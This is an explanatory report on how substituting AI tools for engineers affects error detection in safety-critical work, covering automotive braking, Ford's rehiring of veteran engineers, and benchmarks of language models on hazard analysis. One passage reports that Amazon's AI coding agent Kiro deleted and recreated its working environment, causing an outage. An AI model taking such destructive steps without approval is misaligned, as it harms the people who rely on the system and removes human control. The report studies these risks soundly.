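# Replacing engineers with AI tools in safety-critical work: what happens to error detection

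## What does finding errors involve in safety-critical engineering?

Safety-critical engineering is the design and checking of systems whose failure can kill or injure people, such as cars, aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. Much of the work is looking for errors. Before there is anything to build, engineers search for hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm in some conditions. Later they look for mistakes in the design, the code and the test results, and then someone outside the project looks again. The share of the errors present that a person, tool or process finds is its detection rate. None of these checks has a detection rate of 100%, so safety depends on several people looking at the same product in different ways.

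Generative tools, which use a model to produce text, code or designs on request, can now draft many of the documents involved. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, lists studies in which large language models (LLMs) produced several of the standard safety analyses, and mentions vendors who claim to cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. Such claims encourage substitution, which means giving a tool work that skilled staff did while cutting those staff, not replacing them when they leave, or not hiring them. The effect of substitution on error detection depends on how engineers find errors, which one fairly ordinary product is enough to show.

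### An emergency brake, from requirements to review

An automatic emergency brake monitors the road ahead through a camera or radar and brakes when a crash is close and the driver has not reacted. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) lists two opposite ways it can cause harm. The car may fail to stop before an obstacle and hit it, or it may brake because the system detected an object that was not there. On a motorway with traffic close behind, braking for a false detection can be more dangerous than failing to stop.

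Work starts with requirements, a written statement of what the brake must and must not do. Some come from the law. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road safety, and its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amends a standard that makes such brakes compulsory on all new light vehicles. The deadline is September 2029, but NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move it to 2031, according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). The standard has two tests for false alarms, a steel plate lying in the road and a drive between two vehicles, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a page by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems. A manufacturer that copied only those two tests into its requirements would have nothing about shadows.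 Yet truck drivers have told NHTSA about brakes that fired at shadows, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. The people who can catch such a gap are the systems engineers who write the requirements, the designers and testers who work from them, and anyone who has dealt with complaints about an earlier model.

The next step is hazard analysis, a structured search for hazards and their causes before anyone uses the system. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, describe it as partly brainstorming, with results that depend on the analysts' experience, attentiveness, creativity and technical knowledge. A group usually does the analysis, with brake, sensor and safety specialists in one room, where each can find what the others overlook. There are several methods for structuring the search.

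In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail, such as a wheel-speed sensor sticking at one value, and work out what each failure would do to the car. The method covers broken parts thoroughly but is weak at finding problems that arise while every part is working.

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, such as full braking on an empty road. It branches down through the combinations of causes that could produce the event until it reaches basic faults. There is no single right tree, and Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different ones for the same system.

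HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, originated in the chemical industry. A team goes through the design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to every flow or signal. For the brake, "more" prompts the team to ask what happens when the wheels get more braking than the controller commanded.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. It starts from the premise, explained in *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), that a system can be unsafe even when nothing in it has failed. The analysts list every command a controller can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to hold it for too long or too short a time. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) uses as a baseline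 an STPA of an emergency brake in which one of the unsafe actions is a brake command with no risk of collision. The analysts then turn each unsafe action into a constraint on the controller. For the opposite case, a missing brake command, *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) gives the constraint that the system must signal the brakes when an object approaches and it detects an imminent collision. To prevent unnecessary braking, somebody has to think of the reverse constraint, that the system must not signal the brakes when there is no risk of collision.

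Carmakers also carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), as the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 requires. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes the scoring in the standard's first edition. Engineers rate each hazardous event for exposure (E0 to E4, how often the driving situation occurs), severity (S0 to S3, up to fatal injuries) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 means difficult or impossible to control), then add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, requires only ordinary quality management.

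Suppose the team rates false braking on a busy motorway as E4 and S3. If they think the driver behind has almost no chance of avoiding the crash, they add C3 and get ASIL D. With C2 they get ASIL C. If somebody argues that following drivers can generally cope, the rating is C0 and the event needs no special safety measures. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFARI* that the level follows mechanically from the ratings, but choosing the ratings takes expert judgement about traffic, vehicle dynamics and human reactions. The nine language models they tested did badly at this task.

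An emergency brake can activate on an empty road without any malfunction, because a camera working exactly as its designers intended may still mistake a shadow for a car. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of insufficiency. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448 uses unintended braking by an emergency brake as an example, with rear-end collisions and falling passengers as the possible harm.

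Each hazard that survives this stage becomes a safety goal, which designers break down into requirements for hardware and software. One goal in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) is to "avoid unnecessary braking above comfort level" in a given scenario. A designer might require the camera and radar to agree before the car brakes at full force. Design reviewers and sensor suppliers can find errors here, such as a radar that cannot do what the design assumes.

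The programmer, a colleague who reads the code and automatic analysis tools can each catch errors in it. Some of these errors are small. Land Line reports that the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 vehicles because their radar software does not save a setting correctly. The software uses a default instead, which places the radar further left than it is, and the truck may brake for objects in the next lane. A reviewer who knew what the setting was for might have caught the error by reading the code, and a tester might have caught it by comparing the stored value with the radar's actual position.

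Test engineers then check the brake against its requirements, which works well for the situations those requirements cover. Under ISO 21448, they also need evidence for situations nobody wrote down, and much of it comes from driving. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example, in which unintended braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human. The benchmark is the average distance between such collisions, B = M/A, where M is the distance all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. The example assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, so if the true rate is exactly at the benchmark, the chance of seeing none over a distance d is e^(−d/B). For that chance to fall to 5%, d has to be about three times B. If humans cause one such collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), the test cars must drive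 about three million kilometres without any unintended braking, and the required distance increases as collisions become rarer. Finding a hazard this way takes much longer than a meeting in which a colleague might have pointed it out.

An independent assessor does the last check before release by reading the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor's distance from the project is a strength, but assessors mostly see documents. Siddique observes that two FMEA tables can look identical when one came from careful thought and the other from a reviewer who approved a tool's draft without properly checking it.

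Drivers then find the errors that everyone paid to look for them has missed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) covers Hyundai's recall of 421,078 vehicles that may brake earlier than their drivers expect because of how the company tuned the camera software. Hyundai began to investigate in January 2025 after an owner's complaint, reproduced the behaviour on 19 June, and decided on a recall on 11 May 2026. By then it had 376 reports, including four rear-end crashes with four alleged injuries. The filing mentions no AI engineering tool, but it is a fair indication of how long a missed error can take to surface.

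### Errors on the page and errors that leave nothing to see

An error of commission is something in the work that is wrong. For example, if the HARA table rates the severity of a motorway collision as S0, "no injuries", any competent reader can see the false rating and object to it.

In an error of omission, something that should be in the work is missing. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) includes a complete HARA table, with a separate row for unintended braking while driving on a road or motorway. If that row were deleted, every remaining line would still be correct, and a reviewer who checked them all would find no mistake. The hazard would have no rating, so it would get no safety goal and therefore no requirement or test, and the test report would still show a full set of passes.

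To catch an omitted hazard, a reviewer has to identify it from a source other than the document, such as experience with a similar product, a guide word, or owners' complaints. This is harder to schedule than checking what is written, because nobody can tell when it is complete. Siddique argues that no one can verify before deployment that a hazard list contains everything that could cause harm. He adds that a plausible but incomplete list from an AI tool does not count as a malfunction under current definitions, so the usual ways of qualifying a tool would not flag it.

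False braking is now a well-known hazard, and a competent brake team is very unlikely to leave it out. Here it represents hazards that are not yet well known.

### How checkers fail

Three terms describe what can happen to people who work with automation. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. An engineer who skims a tool's forty-first hazard table because the first forty were in good order is complacent if the tool is not reliable enough to justify skimming. Automation bias is relying on what a tool reports, or doesn't report, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead an engineer to miss an omission, for example by concluding that false braking is not a concern because the tool did not list it. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse, or never acquiring it because a tool does the work that would have provided practice.

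Complacency and bias can affect even an expert who is working well. Siddique, drawing on the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes both to the way attention works rather than to carelessness. He cites general research on automation and studies of other professions, but has no measurements from safety engineers. Deskilling is slower, and it removes the knowledge of hazards that a person needs to find an omission.

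### The arithmetic of independent checks

None of the checks the brake goes through has to be excellent, provided that they are independent, meaning that a fault missed by one check is no more likely to be missed by the others. If three independent checks each catch 80% of faults, only 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Substitution can take several forms, which affect this calculation differently. If teams shrink, one of the three checks may disappear, raising the share of faults that get through from 0.8% to 4%. If schedules are shortened, everyone keeps their job but has less time. Siddique considers a safety analysis cut from 40 hours to 24 and assumes, without data, that the ability to find problems falls in proportion. Each check would then catch 48% of faults instead of 80%, and about 14% would get through all three. If junior posts go unfilled, nothing changes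 at first, because the senior engineers still catch their 80%. Error detection gets worse years later, when they retire and nobody has had the practice to succeed them.

Replacing engineers entirely with AI tools threatens the independence of the checks. If one model writes the brake's code, generates the tests and reviews the result, it may misread a requirement the same way all three times. Suppose 10% of faults lie in a blind spot that all three checks share, and each check independently catches 80% of the rest. All the faults in the blind spot escape, plus 0.8% of the other 90%, for a total of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.107, or 10.7%. That is about thirteen times the 0.8% that would escape with no shared blind spot. In general, if a share b of faults lies in the blind spot and each of n checks catches a share p of the others, the share that escapes is b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^n.

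| Checks | Faults that escape, no shared blind spot | Faults that escape, 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 80% | 4% | 13.6% |
| Three at 80% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Four at 80% | 0.16% | 10.1% |
| Three at 95% | 0.01% | 10.0% |

In the right-hand column, adding or improving checks of the same kind barely helps. Only a check that can detect errors in the blind spot brings the figure below 10%. The 10% overlap is assumed for this calculation, and the real overlap could be much smaller or larger.

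Human checks overlap too, so the left-hand column makes them look better than they are. Schildbach, citing earlier research, writes that versions of the same software from independent teams are likely to contain the same errors. ISO 26262 accounts for this by letting engineers assign lower integrity levels to redundant parts only if those parts are sufficiently independent. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) records an open investigation into Daimler trucks that allegedly brake with nothing in front of them. Three successive versions of one braking system have similar rates of alleged failures, while a different system on the same truck models draws far fewer claims. These are only allegations, and other causes could explain the gap, but it is roughly what one would expect if developers miss the same errors from one version to the next.

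Siddique gives a formula with the same structure for three human analysts and an AI tool, all working without seeing each other's results. With his illustrative values, the group misses about 12% of the safety issues. Their shared blind spot accounts for nearly all of that, and everything else adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

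## Are organisations replacing engineers with AI tools, and what has happened where they did?

Safety analysis takes skilled engineers a lot of time, and companies pay for it before they have sold anything. *Generative AI as a gap filler*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes an "economic safety gap" that opens when developers produce new technology faster than existing methods can assess and certify it. Those methods can cost so much that a product is no longer worth making. The article proposes an assistant, built on a generative model, that would look for hazards, derive safety requirements from the system's architecture and help plan the tests, leaving engineers more time for complicated cases. Fraunhofer reports better early results when the model can retrieve relevant documents, but accepts that language models need to become more reliable before safety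 work can depend on them.

The best argument for such tools is that faster analysis could let teams do more of it. Designs keep changing, and an analysis of an earlier version can easily miss a hazard introduced later. In Siddique's illustrative case, a tool cuts an analysis from 40 hours to 24. If a design goes through five versions and the team has 120 hours for analysis, it can analyse three versions without the tool and all five with it.

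If the faults are spread evenly over the versions and a full analysis catches 80% of those in the version it examines, the slow method finds 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the total. Siddique assumed that detection falls in proportion to the hours, so each quick analysis would catch 48% of the faults in its version, and five of them would also find 48% of the total. The quick method therefore matches the slow one under a fairly pessimistic assumption about its quality, and finds more if using the tool reduces detection by less than that. A small company that currently does no formal analysis would gain even from a mediocre one.

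But this works only if the team spends the saved hours on more analysis. If a manager keeps to three analyses and books the other 48 hours as a saving, the team finds 0.6 × 0.48 = 29% of the faults with the same tool. These figures come from a toy model and nobody has measured them in a real safety team, but they show why it matters whether a company buys a tool to extend its engineers' work or to employ fewer engineers.

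### Job cuts are not proof of replacement

Showing that AI tools have replaced engineers requires evidence that the tools now do the work of the lost jobs, and published data rarely include it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts in the US, found that employers gave AI as a reason for roughly 55,000 of about 1.2 million cuts in 2025, or under 5%. The count covers every kind of job and relies on what employers said about their plans.

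Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate how far AI is replacing staff. Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short* attributes manufacturers' rush into AI partly to Wall Street's enthusiasm for its potential to cut costs, so a firm that is shrinking for ordinary reasons may like to call it automation. A firm that has handed safety work to an AI tool, however, would have good reason not to disclose it.

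The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Detroit's carmakers have cut more than 20,000 white-collar jobs, and that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried positions since its peak in 2020. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the US. But the article gives no figures for how many of the lost jobs were in engineering or how many were cut because of an AI tool, so these totals don't show how many engineers AI has replaced.

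Some evidence, though not about safety work, suggests that replacement was not very widespread, at least up to last year. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, cites a 2025 MIT study in which only 5% of companies were getting a meaningful return from their generative AI pilots. She notes that people have contested the study, and tools have improved a good deal since. She also cites an Nvidia vice president who said that AI still costs far more than human labour.

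Nobody seems to publish figures on how many safety engineers AI tools have replaced. A count based on announcements would miss employers that use AI tools instead of filling junior posts. The available evidence is therefore individual cases, and Ford's is the best known.

### What happened at Ford

On 24 June 2026, a day before a consumer survey ranked Ford first among mainstream brands, its executives explained the improvement to reporters on a press call. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* has the fullest account. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected that just introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality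 product. He added that Ford had paid too little attention to the engineers who had been through many product cycles.

Many of those engineers had already left, and Poon said they did so before anyone could use their knowledge to improve the tools, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. Moore (2026) says in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* that they "retired or left". As a result, according to The Next Web, the tools amplified weak inputs when they should have caught design flaws.

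This is plausible. Software that compares a design with its written requirements can find a bracket that is too thin for the stated load, but it cannot detect that the stated load omits something that broke the same bracket ten years ago. An engineer who was there might notice the omission. But Poon gave no such example, and none of the coverage describes a specific fault that Ford's tools missed and a veteran would have found.

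Over about three years, Ford added some 350 experienced engineers. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to TTNews. They train younger staff and correct the AI tools, but their most important job for error detection is reviewing designs. A Ford release quoted by Fox Business describes them as internal auditors who are free from daily production schedules and run mandatory weekly reviews to look for possible failures before a blueprint reaches the factory. Moore reports that this replaced a "find-and-fix" approach, in which Ford identified problems after they reached the factory floor.

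Taking these people off the production schedule was probably as important as their experience. A reviewer who also has to meet the deadline for a part has a motive to overlook problems with it. Ford added a check that was somewhat more independent of the work, at a stage when errors are still cheap to correct.

### Did Ford really fire engineers, fail with AI and hire them back?

The story spread in roughly that form, but several parts of it are not supported by the evidence. FOX 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges*, for example, reported that Ford had hired several hundred engineers "after AI-related layoffs".

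The first problem is that "rehired" may not describe all the specialists Ford added. Rosenholtz updated the text and headline of *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* after Ford said in a statement that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Any who were promoted had never left. However, a spokesperson gave Rogelberg a nearly identical statement saying that Ford "hired" them, and the executives on the call spoke of bringing specialists back. The Next Web describes them as "rehired, newly hired, or promoted". Ford doesn't appear to have given numbers for each group, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the 350 were returning.

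There is also no evidence that Ford dismissed these people because it had AI tools. The Next Web found Poon vague about why they left, and retirement, buyouts or ordinary job cuts would all produce the same gap. Ford's executives did admit that they relied on automated systems while experienced people were leaving, and that the systems didn't make up for the loss. That meets this report's definition of substitution only if the tools took over work those people had done, which is likely for some of the work but isn't documented.

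The AI system that Ford describes in most detail is a set of cameras, which began as ordinary smartphones, monitoring the assembly line. According to Rogelberg, more than 1,000 of them in 33 plants check things like hose and electrical connections and alert the operator before a badly fitted part moves on. The system uses image recognition, not generative AI, to find visible assembly mistakes. It doesn't assess whether the hose should be there at all, as an engineer would. Poon's remark about ingesting design requirements suggests that Ford also had something closer to a design assistant, but he didn't name it or explain what it did.

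Ford kept its AI tools and bought more. Politis reports that in an October earnings call, when the hiring of veterans was well under way, Galhotra told investors that Ford was deploying AI "across the entire industrial system". The company has also set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests, according to The Next Web. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* quotes Poon explaining that the tests let Ford quickly rerun the whole validation if a programmer changes the software late in development. This is an example of the "more analysis for the same money" argument, and there is no reason to doubt that such retesting catches errors a hurried team would miss.

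Farley himself said in an interview by Noble (2026), in *Q&A*, that AI tools are necessary but not sufficient. He gave low-pressure casting, a way of making metal parts, as an example of know-how that technology cannot replace. He also said that he tracks how many tokens each plant uses, which are the units of text that a language model processes. Plants "south of the border" often use 10 to 100 times as many as some others in North America, and he sees a correlation between token use and quality. His explanation is that the plants with the best quality culture are the ones that turn to AI. If he is right, the correlation doesn't show that AI improved quality, but it is some evidence against the idea that using more AI makes quality worse.

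### What Ford's recalls and survey results can tell us

Many accounts blame AI for Ford's large number of recalls. *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026) gives NHTSA's count of 153 Ford recalls in 2025. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls across the industry, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Ford accounted for about a sixth of those recalls and over 40% of the vehicles. SlashGear's *Ford Has Had 19 Recalls In 2026 (And It's Only March)* (2026) and later reports cover 2026.

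| Period | Ford recalls | Vehicles covered | Count given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 153 | 12,958,128 | Kalmowitz |
| 2026, to March | 19 | 7,399,060 | SlashGear |
| 2026, to late June | 51 | More than 11 million | The Next Web |
| 2026, to 24 September | 75 | 14,037,387 | Kalmowitz |

At the pace of the first nine months, Ford would finish 2026 with around 100 recalls, a third fewer than in 2025. But the number of recalled vehicles has already passed the 2025 total, and a single recall in February accounts for 4.4 million of them. According to SlashGear, those vehicles could lose communication with a trailer, which might disable its lights or brakes, and a software update fixes the problem. One mistake in widely shared software can therefore lead to more recalled vehicles than dozens of mechanical mistakes.

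The timing makes it hard to blame generative AI for much of this. Another large 2026 recall covers the windscreen wipers of about 600,000 vehicles made between 2020 and 2022. Engineers designed those vehicles before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. UAW-Ford's *Quality Leadership Message* (2026), a notice for factory workers, attributes customers' poor opinion of Ford's quality to older models, durability problems with older engines and transmissions, and unstable launches of the 2020 and 2021 model years. It doesn't list AI as a cause. Older automated systems could have played some part, but nobody has traced a particular recall to one.

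Recall counts also rise when companies look harder for defects. In November 2024 NHTSA announced a $165 million penalty against Ford for recalling cars with faulty rear-view cameras too slowly and for giving the agency incomplete information. The settlement required Ford to check that every recall from the previous three years had covered the right vehicles, and to file new recalls where necessary. An independent third party oversees Ford's compliance. Some of the record total in 2025 may therefore come from old errors found through this review, which would be a sign of better detection.

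Across the industry, vehicle recalls that NHTSA classes as influenced by the agency rose from 40 in 2024 to 102 in 2025, while other vehicle recalls fell from 910 to 789. The report doesn't break these figures down by manufacturer, so we can't tell from them how much of Ford's total was due to regulatory pressure. They do show that this pressure varies enough from year to year to distort a comparison.

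The costs are also hard to interpret. Rogelberg says recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and that one recall of nearly 700,000 crossovers in 2025 brought an estimated charge of $570 million. For 2026 the company expects more than $1 billion in "warranty and material costs", which may not cover the same things. Farley says a fall in warranty and recall spending has helped Ford by hundreds of millions of dollars. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator and expects recall numbers to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones, but he wouldn't give a date. He is surely right about the lag, but it also means his prediction can't be checked yet.

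Ford's evidence of success is the US Initial Quality Study by the market-research firm JD Power, in which it rose from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026. JD Power (2026) recorded 152 problems per 100 Ford vehicles, against 177 for the average mass-market brand. Across all brands, only Porsche (138) and Genesis (151) did better.

The study counts problems that show up in the first 90 days of ownership, whether or not they affect safety. It draws on repair records and a survey of 78,514 buyers and lessees, and covers things like seats, climate control and phone connections. Better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement this year. The study would not count brakes that fail in a car's fourth year, so Ford could deserve its first place and still have missed a lethal design error.

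Even as a measure of general quality, the ranking can't separate the effect of the 350 engineers from that of other changes. The whole industry improved from 192 problems per 100 vehicles to 175, the best annual gain since 1997. Rosenholtz reports that Ford reorganised in 2023, putting engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under Galhotra. The new tests and cameras arrived over the same period. Any of these might have helped, and Ford had no comparison group without the veterans.

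The direct evidence that automated systems fell short at Ford comes from its executives' own statements. These deserve some weight because companies rarely volunteer that they misjudged a technology they are still promoting to investors. However, the story also flatters Ford, and the executives told it shortly before the company won a prize. I think their statements are good evidence that the automated systems did not adequately replace experienced engineers, but no evidence of how many safety faults got through.

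### Amazon's outages

Amazon's engineers use generative coding tools on systems where a bad change shows up within minutes, although its shops and cloud services are not safety-critical in the sense used here. The company announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had earlier predicted that generative AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but he said AI was not really the reason for the October cuts, at least for the moment.

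The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption in December. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region and blamed human error, saying an engineer had broader access permissions than they should have had. Both accounts can be true, because the agent took a destructive step and the control that should have required someone to approve it was missing. Amazon said it had since introduced compulsory peer review for access to live systems.

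In March, after an outage of several hours on Amazon's shopping site, the newspaper described an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of incidents. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

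Even by Amazon's account, an engineer acted on a tool's wrong answer without catching the error, which looks like automation bias. The evidence for a link to job cuts is much weaker. Some engineers told the *Financial Times* that they were dealing with more incidents because of the cuts, and Amazon denied it. Outsiders can't tell who is right without figures for incidents per change before and after the cuts.

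### Drafting transport rules with a chatbot

Errors in a safety rule can spread to every company that designs to it. In January 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, based on internal records and staff interviews, that the US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in about 30 days, and a presenter told staff that the tool could do 80 to 90% of the writing. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel said the rules didn't need to be perfect or even very good, only good enough.

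Faster drafting can bring safety rules into force sooner, and much of the text that accompanies a regulation is routine. In the demonstration, one employee recalled, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but appeared to lack the text that would go into the regulations. That omission was easy to spot, but a missing test condition for an emergency brake would be far harder to catch.

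The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, according to ProPublica. Those losses were part of a wider reduction in the federal workforce, so they don't show that Gemini replaced anyone, but they leave fewer people to check what it writes. ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule, but identified no harm from it. It is still unknown how the department's plan to rely on Gemini will affect the quality of its rules.

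### Nuclear licensing documents

The cost argument is strongest in nuclear power. NuScale, an American reactor company, has said that preparing its application for design certification took more than two million hours of labour and over $500 million. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a generative AI tool to draft the engineering and safety reports that go into applications for construction permits and operating licences. Its supporters say the tool assembles material that engineers have already produced, and that people check and refine the draft.

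Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to this in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). They argue that licensing is meant to work out whether a plant is safe, and that treating it as paperwork misses that purpose. A model can also introduce subtle mistakes into a long technical document, and a reviewer who has come to trust the tool may miss them.

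Both sides are partly right, depending on which part of the writing the tool does. Copying a pump's specifications into the correct chapter teaches an engineer very little, and a tool may well do it more accurately. But an engineer who tries to explain why the pump's failure can't disable its backup may discover that it can. Having people review the tool's draft doesn't fully solve this problem, because the reviewer starts from a finished argument and has to notice what is missing.

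Neither the announcement nor the critics identify any engineers who lost their jobs to the tool, or any hazard that it left out of a licence application. The developers propose to cut hours of engineering work, including some in which engineers find errors.

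## How well do AI tools find hazards and faults on their own?

Researchers have tested language models on hazard analysis since early 2023. The models quickly produce long lists of plausible hazards, but they are worse at judging how serious a hazard is, and in several tests they left out items that experts had listed. Nobody has strictly measured what share of hazards they detect, because that would require a complete list of the hazards in a system. The evidence is stronger for software faults and breast screening, where people can later check what a tool missed.

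### Rating hazards in cars

The largest test comes from the car industry. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 cases from HARA workshops in which certified safety engineers had analysed one malfunction, unrequested drive force. The cases differ in road, weather, speeds, distances and other road users. The model gets a description of each case and writes down the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then rates exposure, severity and controllability, which together determine the ASIL.

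Nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated 1,000 test cases, with three worked examples provided each time. The main score is macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. For each ASIL, precision P is the share of the model's ratings at that level that match the engineers', and recall R is the share of the engineers' ratings at that level that the model reproduces. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 and matched the engineers' ASIL in 41.5% of cases.

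Wu and colleagues also wrote a crude set of rules for comparison. For example, the rules rate severity S3 whenever the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise go by the difference in speed. The researchers ran each model twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step, and the rules beat most of these 18 set-ups on severity and controllability.

| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Simple rules' macro-F1 | Model set-ups the rules beat |
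|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

Controllability was the hardest rating to get right. In one case, a car is already slowing down from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought the driver had a good chance of avoiding a collision and chose C1, which gives ASIL B. The model chose C3, which gives the stricter ASIL D. A company that relied on the model's rating would waste money on unnecessary safeguards, but the error would not injure anyone.

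The opposite mistake, rating a hazard too low, is more worrying. Among the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C, the models put 14.9% in the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures. Instructing the models to reason step by step first raised that share to 41.0%. It also made several models more accurate overall, probably because the lowest category is so common in the data that choosing it more often produces more correct ratings. A buyer who looked only at accuracy might therefore pick the more dangerous set-up.

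In the written part, the models nearly always identified the right people at risk. They did much worse at describing how the accident happens, where the best score was 0.20 out of 1. Wu and colleagues still write that the models generally do well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. They found that the models tend to omit context such as bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. In their example, the engineers described a car accelerating on a downhill road and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's description had a straight road and gave no distance. But their summary of the scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail that wasn't in its input.

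The test has two larger limitations. The model is told what the malfunction is, so its score doesn't show whether it would think of unintended acceleration on its own. The test also has no score for a human engineer who rates the same 1,000 cases without seeing the answers. Newer models released since then may do better.

### Giving the model a form to fill in

A model that analyses a system from scratch can miss something. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for STPA hazard analysis that tries to prevent this. The model first proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, meaning the controllers in the system and the commands each can give. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it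 can't skip a case such as braking too late.

This works only for controllers and commands on the list. If the model leaves out the driver's ability to override the brake, the software creates no slots for it, and the finished table will still look complete.

Tetteh and colleagues used five models from 2024 and 2025 to look for unsafe control actions in an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o listed 45 per system on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Since each command has four types of unsafe action to check, GPT-4o must have either considered far fewer commands or dismissed far more of the types as irrelevant. No safety engineer scored either model's lists, so the longer ones could be more thorough or just more repetitive.

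A tool can create an omission by itself. Eight of DeepSeek V3's answers broke off early, and the software marked the corresponding actions in its table as not applicable. The software logs this for auditors, but an engineer who reads only the table would think that someone had considered those actions and ruled them out.

Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the study, analysed only AI tools, including this one. Together with Sonnet 4, it covered all eight safeguards the researchers had derived for such tools, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A weaker pair of models covered three. This suggests that better models make better analysts, although the researchers measured coverage by keyword search and found that longer analyses contain more of the keywords.

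Precise instructions also helped. A set of 21 rules written for safety analysis raised the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80% on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

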